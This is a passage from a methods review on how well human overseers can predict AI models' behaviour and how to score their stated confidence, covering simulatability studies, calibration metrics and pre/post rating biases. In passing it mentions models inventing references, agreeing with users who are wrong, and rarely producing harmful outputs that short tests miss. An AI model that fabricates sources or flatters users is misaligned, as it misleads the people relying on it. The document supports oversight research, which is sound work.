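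They attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations alone. But the students answered the same items twice, and no group repeated the test without explanations. In the counterfactual tests, accuracy rose by 2.5 to 9.5 points with all five methods, which might be partly because the students had already seen the items. Accuracy didn't rise across the board in the forward tests, where changes ranged from −2.6 to 5.7 points.

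The students also rated explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" LIME and the composite had the highest average ratings for both kinds of data, although the composite did not clearly improve accuracy. The prototype method had the lowest rating of the five on census records, at 4.2.

Hase and Bansal then checked whether students predicted the model's output on an edited input more accurately when they had rated the explanation of the original input highly. They found no evidence of this. For reviews, they estimated that a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points. The range for census records was almost the same. A useful link is still possible, since a gain of five points per step would add up to a large difference between a rating of 2 and a rating of 6.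 The study gives no grounds for choosing an explanation method by its ratings, but it doesn't prove that ratings are uninformative.

### Confidence with a language model's explanations

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, by Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth, applied the counterfactual test to GPT-4's explanations of its own answers. The 28 volunteers were university students, most of them frequent users of language models. They saw a yes-or-no question and a "robot's" (GPT-4's) answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question. In one example, the robot answered no when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The follow-up question was whether the Oscars could replace the pins if they were modified to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins.

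For every item, participants first rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they could reason about the robot's next answer. They then predicted yes or no and briefly said why. In the first phase they had no explanation, and in the second they saw GPT-4's reasoning about the original question. Their mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while the share of correct predictions rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

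| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Reverses an assumption with an "if" clause | 36% | 40% |
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
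| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

On this scale, 4 meant "confident" and 5 meant "very confident", which is hard to reconcile with 63.4% accuracy on questions where random guessing would get 50%. But ratings of this kind can't measure how overconfident people were.

Hong and Roth describe the results more favourably in the abstract, where they write that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for people as well as for language models acting as predictors. For people, accuracy improved on five types of follow-up, stayed the same on one and fell on another. In the results section, they call the human gains "modest and uneven", which is a fairer description. They give no margin of error for the two-point gain. If each phase had 700 independent predictions, and one in five changed between phases, the 95% margin would be about 3.3 points either way, so the true effect could well be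 zero.

The fixed order of the phases could explain part of either rise. Everyone answered the questions first without explanations and then with them, and no control group answered them twice without explanations. People may feel surer the second time because the question is familiar or they have already committed to an answer. Practice could have raised accuracy slightly, while tiredness could have lowered it and hidden some of the explanations' benefit. A control group would show how much the order matters. For example, if its confidence rose by 0.5 points on the second pass, the explanations would account for about 0.67 of the 1.17-point rise.

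The instructions may also have contributed to the rise in confidence. They encouraged participants to quote the explanation when justifying a prediction, and described it as the robot's reasoning "for the follow-up question". But the reasoning on the example screen is about the original question, and ends with the answer no. A participant who mistook this for the robot's answer to the follow-up would have been very confident and often wrong.

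Participants' comments suggest how a real explanation can raise confidence without improving predictions. Some people found a criterion in the explanation and applied it correctly to the follow-up, while others relied on a plausible detail that didn't settle the matter. One person read that mail carriers had safer work than people in more dangerous jobs, concluded that the robot would call police work dangerous, and gave this as the reason for a wrong prediction. Order effects alone would not produce that kind of mistake, so the explanations themselves probably made some people overconfident, though the size of this effect is unknown.

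### Items, randomness and narrow tasks

In this study, the choice of items affected accuracy far more than the explanations did. Without explanations, accuracy ranged from 36% to 82% depending on how the researchers produced the follow-up question. The 36% is below chance, which suggests that people shared a wrong idea of how the model responds to a reversed assumption. A simulation score therefore means little without a description of the items, and readers can't compare studies that used different items by their scores alone.

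*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to choose counterfactuals badly. Changing only one feature may make the prediction too easy, and random edits can produce inputs that would never occur, such as an impossible medical record. If the new question is too far from the old one, people need facts that the explanation doesn't contain. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A person could understand the explanation perfectly and still not know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. To avoid these problems, Mayne and colleagues used pairs of real records, such as those of two heart patients, that differed in at most two features.

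Randomness in the model's outputs also limits the score. If a model gives its most common answer to each prompt 80% of the time, an overseer who always knows the most common answer will get only about 16 out of 20. Researchers can run each prompt many times and report this maximum beside her score. They can also mark her against the most common answer, or ask her how often the model will give each answer. Some studies avoid sampling outputs by taking a reference score from the model's internal activations, which has its own problems. The maximum does not measure how predictable people find the model, since Schuff and colleagues' participants did not rate a noisy program clearly lower.

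Mayne and colleagues measured the ceiling for two models using a score that expresses the gain from explanations as a share of the possible improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For Qwen3-32B, the explanations produced 35.6% of the possible improvement, and a perfect predictor could have achieved 77.8%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 34.9% and 91.0%. Randomness therefore accounted for some, but not most, of the failures. Hong and Roth's human participants achieved about 5% by the same formula, (0.634 − 0.614) / (1 − 0.614), though on a different task.

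Nearly all these tests involve a single choice between two answers. An overseer who passes one may still fail to predict what a model will do in a long conversation or when it can run programs and delete files. Short tests also miss rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful on one prompt in 100, a test of 20 randomly chosen prompts has an 82% chance of missing it. Researchers who care about a particular failure have to add prompts that provoke it and report those results separately, because the failure will barely change an average over ordinary prompts.

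### Language models in place of human predictors

Mayne and colleagues could test 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions because other language models made the predictions. Explanations improved the accuracy of predictions about every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This is good evidence that the explanations contain usable information, but it doesn't show that people can use it. Hong and Roth's study suggests that language models are a poor guide to how people would predict. Their automated predictors agreed with the human predictions only about 60% of the time, on yes-or-no questions where unrelated guesses would agree about half the time.

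The automated gains in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* were also much larger than the human ones, averaging about 30 points for a weaker language model and 15 for a stronger one. Part of this difference comes from breaking the fourth design rule. People had to guess every time, but the language models could decline, and a refusal counted as a wrong answer. In one condition, explanations raised the weaker model's overall accuracy from 47.6% to 80.7%, mostly because it answered more questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, it would have scored about 69% without explanations and 85% with them, about half the original gain.

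An explanation can also improve predictions by revealing the answer to the question, without revealing anything particular to the model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this by giving a language model one system's step-by-step reasoning and asking it to predict a different system's answers. Reasoning from Llama 3 improved predictions of Llama 3's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of two other systems' answers by an average of 18.2, so about three quarters of the benefit carried over. Mayne and colleagues found the same pattern when they swapped explanations between models that had given the same answer. A model's own explanation helped more than another model's, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain.

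*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) provides the most direct evidence that automated predictors give their own answers instead of predicting the model's. In the study, language models predicted how text classifiers would label items such as film reviews and short biographies. The classifier had mislabelled half the items, so always giving the correct label would score 50%. With only the names of the possible labels and no examples or explanations, the language models scored above 70% on several datasets. To reach 70%, even a predictor that matches every correct label must also match at least 40% of the classifier's errors. These matching errors look like the shared mistakes in the last row of the worked example, where balancing fails to remove the advantage of answering for oneself.

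Adding explanations usually changed these predictions very little. Three of the four language models improved slightly, and the fourth did worse. Telling one of the models to imitate the classifier, even when it disagreed, generally lowered its score.

Researchers can replace the label names with "Class 1" and "Class 2" so that the language model has to learn from the examples what each class means, but Poché and colleagues showed that this creates a new leak. They wrote an empty explanation that only named the class, for instance associating "Class 0" with "surgeon", and it scored higher than every real explanation method they compared it with. They recommend including such an explanation in every automated test that hides the labels, along with several language models and tasks that can't be solved from general knowledge. Their predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason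 before answering, so larger models might make better use of explanations. A more capable model might also be better at the task itself, so researchers would have to check whether a higher score came from that ability or from better use of the explanations.

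## Scoring stated confidence against accuracy

If people state how sure they are of each prediction as a percentage, researchers can score their confidence as well as their accuracy, but different scoring methods can lead to different conclusions. Suppose A, B and C each make ten predictions about a model and each get seven right. A says 90% every time. B says 90% for five predictions and gets all five right, and says 50% for the other five and gets two right. C says 70% every time.

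### Four scores

Let N be the number of judgements and cᵢ the confidence a person states for judgement i, written as a proportion, so that 90% is 0.9. Let yᵢ be 1 if that judgement is right and 0 if it is wrong. The sign Σ means adding up over all the judgements. The simplest score is mean confidence minus accuracy:

gap = (Σ cᵢ) / N − (Σ yᵢ) / N

A positive gap means overconfidence. A's gap is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. B and C both have a mean confidence of 0.70, so their gaps are zero.

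The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier = Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)² / N

Each of A's right predictions adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. The average is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. Someone who says 50% every time also scores 0.25, however many predictions are right, so A's percentages scored no better than that.

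Expected calibration error (ECE) starts by sorting judgements into bins of similar confidence:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of judgements in bin m, confₘ is their mean confidence, accₘ is the share that are right, and the sum runs over the bins. B has two bins of five, so B's ECE is 0.5 × |0.9 − 1.0| + 0.5 × |0.5 − 0.4| = 0.10. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, use ECE to score people's confidence in their own judgements. They pair it with a reliability diagram, which plots accₘ against confₘ so that overconfident bins fall below the diagonal. (Some chatbot studies use "calibration" for the closeness of people's trait ratings to a reference score, which is a different quantity.)

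The area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, or AUC, measures discrimination. To draw the curve, researchers choose a confidence cut-off and plot the share of right judgements at or above it against the share of wrong ones, then repeat this for every cut-off. The area under the curve can also be found by counting pairs:

AUC = (W + T/2) / (R × E)

R and E are the numbers of right and wrong judgements, so there are R × E ways to pair a right judgement with a wrong one. W is the number of pairs in which the right judgement has the higher confidence, and T is the number of ties, or pairs with equal confidence. B has 7 × 3 = 21 pairs, with W = 15 and T = 6, so its score is (15 + 6/2) / 21 = 0.86. A score of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. Some papers, including that of Steyvers and colleagues, print the formula without the term for ties. Taken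 literally, that version would give A and C a score of 0.

| Person | Stated confidence | Gap | Brier | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% every time | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% on five (all right), 50% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| C | 70% every time | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 |

C is perfectly calibrated, but C's confidence does not show which predictions are wrong. If a colleague had time to recheck five of B's predictions, the five marked 50% would include all three mistakes. Five of C's, picked at random, would include one and a half on average. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a language model that has well-calibrated confidence but weak discrimination, and is wrong 25% of the time. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, it would also have to withhold more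 than half of its right answers.

### What the Brier score combines

B has the best Brier score despite being less well calibrated than C, because the Brier score also reflects discrimination. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) sets out a standard way to split it into three parts:

Brier = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

With acc as the person's overall accuracy, the parts are:

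- calibration = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × (confₘ − accₘ)²
- resolution = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × (accₘ − acc)²
- uncertainty = acc × (1 − acc)

Resolution is high when accuracy differs a lot between bins. The split is exact if all the judgements in a bin have the same stated confidence, as they do here.

| Person | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
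| C | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The uncertainty term depends only on accuracy, so an easy test can produce a low Brier score even when calibration is poor. Someone who always says 100% and is right 90% of the time scores 0.10, while someone who always says 60% and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24 despite perfect calibration. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, therefore warns against comparing Brier scores between datasets with different outcome rates, or reading a low score as a sign of good calibration. A better baseline is acc × (1 − acc), the score of someone who always states their overall accuracy.

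A Brier score can also be high, and therefore poor, even when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones very well. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and says 90% for every right answer and 80% for every wrong one. Her AUC is 1, the maximum, but her Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than if she had said 50% throughout.

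One advantage of the Brier score for study design is that honest answers give the best expected score. If a person's true chance of being right is 70%, saying 90% worsens her expected score by 0.2² = 0.04, the difference between A and C. Researchers can therefore pay participants by Brier score without giving them much reason to exaggerate.

### Few judgements and arbitrary bins

Ten predictions are too few to show that A is overconfident. A person who is right 90% of the time will get seven or fewer out of ten correct about 7% of the time.

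Small samples are a worse problem for ECE, because chance differences between confidence and accuracy can only raise it. *V-ECE* (2026) points out that the usual estimate is above zero even when calibration is perfect. Suppose the overseer makes 20 predictions, five each at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and her true chance of being right always equals her stated confidence. Her ECE will still average about 0.15, or about 0.05 with 200 predictions spread the same way. A study that gives one group more questions than another could therefore find a difference in ECE even when the groups are equally well calibrated.

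ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If a researcher put all of B's predictions into one bin from 50% to 100%, B's ECE would fall from 0.10 to 0, because underconfidence at 90% would cancel overconfidence at 50%. Narrow bins avoid this but hold fewer judgements. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the best number of bins depends on the sample size, and that bins holding equal numbers of judgements gave less biased results than bins of equal width.

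When answers cluster at round numbers, expected calibration error (ECE) is more sensitive to where the bins start and end. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), GPT-5.2 mostly stated values such as 90, 95 and 100, and its ECE changed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins. People also favour round numbers. The simplest solution is to offer a few fixed percentages and treat each as its own bin.

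### Averages that hide opposite errors

*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports all four scores for 554 placement decisions by GPT-4.1, of which 53% were right. The gap between the model's average stated confidence and its accuracy was only 0.013, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancelled out, but the ECE was 0.152. The AUC was 0.648, and the Brier score of 0.253 was no better than the 0.249 that would result from stating 53% confidence in every decision.

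The same study also measured confidence using the probabilities the model assigned to its outputs. These averaged 97%, and the gap was 0.438. Rescaling them reduced the gap to almost zero but left the AUC about the same (0.644 before and 0.623 after). A formula can easily correct this kind of overconfidence, but it can't supply missing information about which answers are wrong.

Errors can also cancel between people. Suppose two overseers both say 70% every time, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 50%. Each has an ECE of 0.20, but pooling the overseers' judgements in one bin gives an ECE of 0. Pooling reduces the small-sample problem, so researchers often have to choose between a noisy score for each person and a steadier group score that hides individual differences.

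### Hard and easy items

People tend to be overconfident on hard items and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does. In Hong and Roth's study, accuracy ranged from 36% on the hardest type of question to 82% on the easiest. A person with those accuracies who always reported 65% confidence would be overconfident by 29 points on the hardest type and underconfident by 17 on the easiest. Researchers could make this person look overconfident or underconfident overall just by changing the mix of questions.

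Part of the effect can come from the method. A scale from 50% to 100% allows only overconfidence from a person who is guessing and only underconfidence from one who is always right. Luck also contributes if researchers call an item hard because the same participants got it wrong. They can avoid this by using other people's answers to sort the items.

Very hard tasks can produce extreme overconfidence. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who said they were 100% sure scored about 0.45 on average with access to language models and 0.35 without it. The group with access was better calibrated because its members scored higher at the same stated confidence, even though they also reported higher confidence throughout.

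### Sorting people by their scores

Researchers often study self-assessment by dividing people into quarters by test score and plotting each quarter's average self-rating beside its average score. The lowest quarter usually appears to overrate itself badly and the highest to underrate itself. Kruger and Dunning concluded from such results that people who lack a skill also lack the ability to notice that they lack it.

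Low scorers can seem to overestimate themselves, and high scorers to underestimate themselves, even if everyone has the same skill and judges it perfectly. Suppose every person has a 70% chance of getting each of 20 predictions right and expects to get 14. By luck alone, the lowest quarter will average about 11.4 and the highest about 16.6. The lowest quarter then seems to overestimate itself by about 2.6 answers and the highest to underestimate itself by the same amount. This is regression to the mean. People picked for extreme scores were partly lucky or unlucky, and their expectations don't include that luck.

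If everyone in Xue and colleagues' video study had been equally skilled, luck alone would have given the lowest- and highest-scoring quarters scores of about 48% and 77%, not far from the actual 45% and 82%. Researchers can check for this effect of luck by sorting people by their scores on half of the items and scoring them on the other half. If everyone were equally skilled, the apparent over- and underestimation would then disappear.

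Fleming and Lau add that some of Kruger and Dunning's pattern is to be expected, because people who perform worse have less information to base a rating on.

### Discrimination depends on accuracy

AUC tends to rise when a task gets easier. At the extreme, a person who guesses every answer can't tell which ones are right, because they are right only by chance. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared easy and hard versions of visual tasks in three large datasets. AUC was much higher on the easy versions, with an average effect size of 2.29 standard deviations. If an explanation raises both accuracy and AUC, people may therefore not have become any better at judging their own answers.

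Psychologists often correct for this with M-Ratio, which divides the sensitivity implied by people's confidence ratings by the sensitivity of their answers. Rahnev found that M-Ratio depended only weakly on task difficulty, but it becomes unstable when accuracy is below about 69%. This seriously limits its use here, because the overseer scored 60% and Hong and Roth's volunteers scored 61% to 63%. Comparing conditions with similar accuracy is safer for prediction tests this hard.

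Raising all of one's ratings equally should not change AUC, because it depends only on the order of the ratings. In practice, people who say 100% nearly every time produce many ties, which pull the score towards 0.5. When Rahnev recoded ratings to make people look more or less confident overall, AUC changed by about half a standard deviation, and higher confidence gave higher scores.

Individual scores also need a lot of data. When Rahnev computed measures like AUC separately from odd and even trials, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.42 with samples of 50 trials and 0.86 with 100. He recommends at least 100 trials per person, and 400 for studies of differences between people. With only 20 predictions, the overseer's AUC could easily fall between 0.24 and 0.76 even if her confidence were unrelated to accuracy.

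### People's confidence in language models' answers

In a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers and colleagues used ECE and AUC to compare people's confidence in language models' answers with the models' own confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers took from the probabilities it assigned to its answers.

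| Measure | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, people with ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE, people with matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC, model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, people with ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC, people with matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

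Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in ECE between people and the model the calibration gap, and the difference in AUC the discrimination gap. For GPT-4o, the calibration gap was 0.024, but the discrimination gap was the largest of the three, at 0.188. People's estimates for trivia answers were fairly accurate on average, but people were poor at telling which answers were wrong. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable did about as well as the rest. For GPT-3.5, people who rated their expertise in a topic above 50% had an AUC of 0.600, against 0.579 for the others, and the two groups' ECEs were almost equal.

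The calibration results depend partly on the choice of questions. The researchers included many questions on which the models were unsure, which lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 85% to 63% and GPT-3.5's from 63% to 55%. The same confidence would have looked less excessive with an ordinary mix of questions. But the choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM2, whose accuracy barely changed (51% to 50%) and whose users had the highest ECE. Each person also made too few judgements to compute ECE individually, so the researchers pooled them, and individuals may have been less well calibrated than the table suggests. All three models are old, and the gaps may differ in size for current ones.

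In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that said the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The explanations were long (typically 64 to 115 words), short (24 to 34 words), or a bare statement of about nine words with no reasons. Longer explanations made people more confident but didn't help them pick out wrong answers. Average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the data were about four times as likely if length had no effect on AUC as if it had one. Both scores were lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers assigned the "sure" and "not sure" wording regardless of the model's actual confidence, which made it a misleading cue.

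To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Both gaps narrowed, as the table shows. However, the researchers chose the boundaries between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to get the best ECE and AUC from the same data, which exaggerates the improvement. Averaged over all the boundaries they tried for GPT-3.5, AUC was 0.649 and ECE was 0.203, so the improvement was a little over half of that in the table. Honest wording therefore probably helps, but by less than the table shows. It didn't improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions, because they lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted.

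People can also learn to correct for a model's overconfidence if they find out when it was wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI was right, based on its stated confidence, across 50 trials with feedback after each. Among those who saw an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten.

Participants in that study answered only "correct" or "wrong", so Li and Steyvers adapted ECE to compare the share of answers people accepted at each confidence level with the share that were right. This version can penalise sensible behaviour. If answers at some level are right 70% of the time and nothing else distinguishes them, the best strategy is to accept them all, which counts as an error of 0.30.

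### What to report

At a minimum, a study that scores stated confidence should report:

- the number of judgements per person, the share that were right, and the share that guessing would get right
- mean confidence minus accuracy, with a margin of error that allows for repeated judgements by the same people on the same items
- the number of judgements at each confidence level and the share of them that were right
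- the average AUC across people, how ties were counted, and how many people had no score because all their answers were right or all were wrong

Readers who have the counts at each confidence level can compute ECE themselves and see whether a large error comes from a few judgements. Researchers who report ECE should state the bins and whether they pooled judgements across people, and those who report a Brier score should give acc × (1 − acc) beside it. When they compare two conditions, they should give the accuracy for each, since a difference in AUC or Brier score may come from one test being easier. Scores for individual overseers need far more than 20 predictions each, and with fewer than about 100 per overseer it is better to report only group results.

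## Asking before and after

The overseer rated her ability to predict the model at 4 before the chat and 6 after it. She may have learned how the model behaves, but several other things could have raised her rating even if she hadn't.

### Other reasons for a change

Asking the first question can affect the second answer. Once the overseer has rated how well she can predict the model, she knows what the study is about and may watch the model more closely than she would at work. *Five ways to get a grip on grouped self-assessments of competence*, a guide to evaluating training programmes, recommends using pre-course ratings only as a teaching aid, because they alert learners to the course's goals. She may also remember her first rating and repeat it to seem consistent, or find the second set of questions easier because she has practised.

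A participant's expectations can raise her second rating. After an exercise plainly meant to teach her about the model, she may assume that it worked. She may also guess that the researchers hope it did, and want to please them. A wish to please should raise most ratings together, so researchers can partly check for it by comparing several ratings. In *Neural Transparency*, people who saw a visualisation of their chatbot's traits trusted it more than people who didn't, but the two groups were about equally confident that they could predict its behaviour. A wish to please therefore probably doesn't fully explain the difference in trust.

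The top of the scale limits how far ratings can rise. If one person starts at 3 and another at 6, and both would go up by two points on a longer scale, their change scores on a seven-point scale are 2 and 1. A group that starts out confident will show a small average change however much its members learn.

Extra groups can reveal some of these effects. Researchers could ask a random half of participants for a rating only after the chat. If this half averages 5.1 and the half who also gave a rating before the chat averages 5.5 afterward, asking twice accounts for about 0.4 points. Another group could give both ratings without using the model, though comparing changes between groups requires a separate analysis.

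### Learning more and rating oneself lower

Response shift occurs when an experience changes a person's idea of what a question means. Howard (1980), in *Response-Shift Bias*, warned that it can make the results of even randomised experiments invalid. People who take a course may change their standard while people in the control group keep theirs, so the two groups interpret the same question differently.

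Suppose a new overseer thinks there are three things to predict about a model: how polite it is, how long its answers are and what it refuses to do. She can predict two of them, so she rates herself 5, two thirds of the way up the scale. Over the next week she discovers nine more kinds of behaviour, such as inventing references and agreeing with users who are wrong, and learns to predict four of them.

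| | Behaviours she can predict | Behaviours she knows of | Rating from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| After | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| Before, judged by her later standard | 2 | 12 | 2 |

Each rating is 1 + 6 × (behaviours she can predict / behaviours she knows of). Her change score is −1, although she can now predict three times as many behaviours. If both ratings used her later standard, she would show an improvement of 2 points. Few people would do this arithmetic, but anyone who compares herself with an idea of complete knowledge can shift her standard in the same way.

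As a remedy, Howard suggests asking for the "before" rating afterwards, with a question such as "Thinking back to the start of the week, how well could you predict the model then?" Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen (2011) call this a retrospective pretest, or "thentest". They note that an ordinary first rating has biases of its own, including those that come from people's inexperience with what they are rating and their wish to present themselves in a certain way.

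The two kinds of "before" rating often differ. *Modelling the Effect of Age, Semester of Study and Its Interaction* reports on medical students who rated themselves on 18 skills in first aid and physical examination courses. For 11 of the skills, their retrospective ratings differed detectably from the ones they had given at the start. Their "after" ratings were higher than both "before" ratings for all 18 skills, so the choice of baseline affected the apparent size of the improvement but not its direction.

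Retrospective ratings can also exaggerate learning. People may misremember what they knew, and *The Retrospective Pretest* warns that they may want to show that they learned something, which they can easily do by lowering the "before" rating. In *Revisiting the Retrospective Pretest*, Hill and Betz examined ratings from 100 people in a family programme at 15 sites. The two kinds of "before" rating differed more on questions about socially desirable parenting, which suggests that some parents wanted to look good. Effects based on ordinary first ratings were similar to those in published trials of the same programme. Hill and Betz therefore recommend ordinary first ratings for measuring a programme's effect, and retrospective ones for studying how people experienced the change.

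In *Back to the future*, Hill also questions the claim that retrospective ratings are generally less biased. Response shift exists, but according to Hill it doesn't always occur. A study of overseers could collect both kinds of rating and compare them with a prediction test. If the new overseer had scored near chance on that test at the start, her retrospective 2 would be more believable than her original 5. Researchers can also reduce response shift by describing each point on the scale concretely, which leaves people less room to change what they mean by a 5.

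### The illusion of explanatory depth

Some researchers repeat a rating to find out whether a feeling of understanding survives an attempt to use it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil introduced this approach in 2002. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
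2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of these worked.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth, and found that it was much weaker for facts such as the names of capital cities. In a passage that the blog Skeptophilia quotes, they report that warning people about the later test made the drop smaller but did not remove it. Carelessness with the first rating therefore does not fully explain the drop.

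In the three experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, trying to explain one thing lowered people's ratings of their knowledge of unrelated things. People who had tried to explain a zip, for example, said they knew less about how snow forms. So when people lower their ratings after trying to explain something, part of the drop seems to come from a general loss of confidence rather than from finding a particular gap in their knowledge.

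People may also interpret the question differently the second time. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can mean "How do I use this?" Someone might first rate how well she can use a zip and then, after struggling to explain it, rate how well she understands its teeth and slider. This would be a response shift, and her first rating might have been accurate for the question she had in mind.

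### The same test for explanations of AI

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, applied the method to a program that predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with the predicted risk for each. Colours in the cells showed how much each fact about the borrower raised or lowered the prediction. Forty people recruited through a university took part in video calls with a moderator, and 107 crowdworkers took part alone.

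Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage. In the prediction test, they estimated which of five ranges of risk the program would give for each of six loan requests, and twice picked the riskiest or safest of three requests. They then saw how many of their eight answers matched the program's, along with the correct answers and explanations.

| Rating given after | Working alone (107 people) | With a moderator (40 people) |
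|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | Not asked |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Writing down how the program works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Taking the prediction test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

Only people with a moderator clearly lowered their ratings after writing an explanation. They spent 10.9 minutes writing on average, compared with 6.7 minutes for people working alone, so they may have tried harder and noticed more gaps. Taking the test did not detectably lower ratings in either group, although people with a moderator answered only 2.85 questions correctly and people working alone answered 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Ratings fell in both groups when people saw their results.

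Chromik and colleagues conclude that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. The low scores support this, but the final drop in people's ratings doesn't show how large the illusion was. On the study's scale, 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the facts about a borrower. Someone could understand that and still choose the wrong range of risk. People who had just learned that they got three out of eight right may also have lowered their ratings too far.

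### Choosing when to ask

The change in understanding that a study reports depends on when it takes the second rating. Among the 107 people working alone, self-rated understanding was 0.42 points above the first rating after the explanations and 0.30 above it after the prediction test, but 0.69 below it after the results.

| Schedule | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the session only | Whether people describe themselves differently | Doesn't show what changed their minds |
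| After each task | When their ratings changed | Earlier answers can influence later ones |
| After a prediction test | Whether trying to predict changes how able they feel | Depends on how hard the test felt |
| After feedback on the test | Whether they revise their opinion when they learn their score | No longer measures what they believed on their own |

When an overseer rates her confidence before a test, she has to imagine what predicting the model would involve. Her rating reflects her general impression of the model, which is probably also what guides her at work, where nobody tests her before she decides whether to check an answer. After the test, she can remember hesitating over particular prompts. Her second rating is partly a judgement of how she did on those 20 prompts, so an unusually hard set could lower it even though she knows as much as before.

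A study of false assurance needs to ask people to rate their confidence before the test. A study of whether people can recognise their own mistakes should ask them after the test but before feedback, preferably how many answers they think they got right. Ratings after feedback are useful for designing training, because they show whether a poor score makes people more cautious.

### How the researchers describe the model

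Even a rating people give before using a model can reflect what they have just heard about it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models. A web page presented the model accurately to a third of them, as a more advanced model to another third, and as a less advanced one to the rest. Participants then used the model to create an image, write a message to a recruiter and invent funny acronyms.

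Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, against 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. They also expected it to be more useful and easier to use, with ratings of 4.21 against 3.96 out of 5. Morabito and colleagues say people gave these ratings after seeing the web page, but in their account of the procedure the first survey comes before it. In that order, the web page could not have caused the differences. A difference in perceived intelligence this large would rarely arise by chance, so the account of the procedure probably has the order wrong, but anyone relying on the result should check the order.

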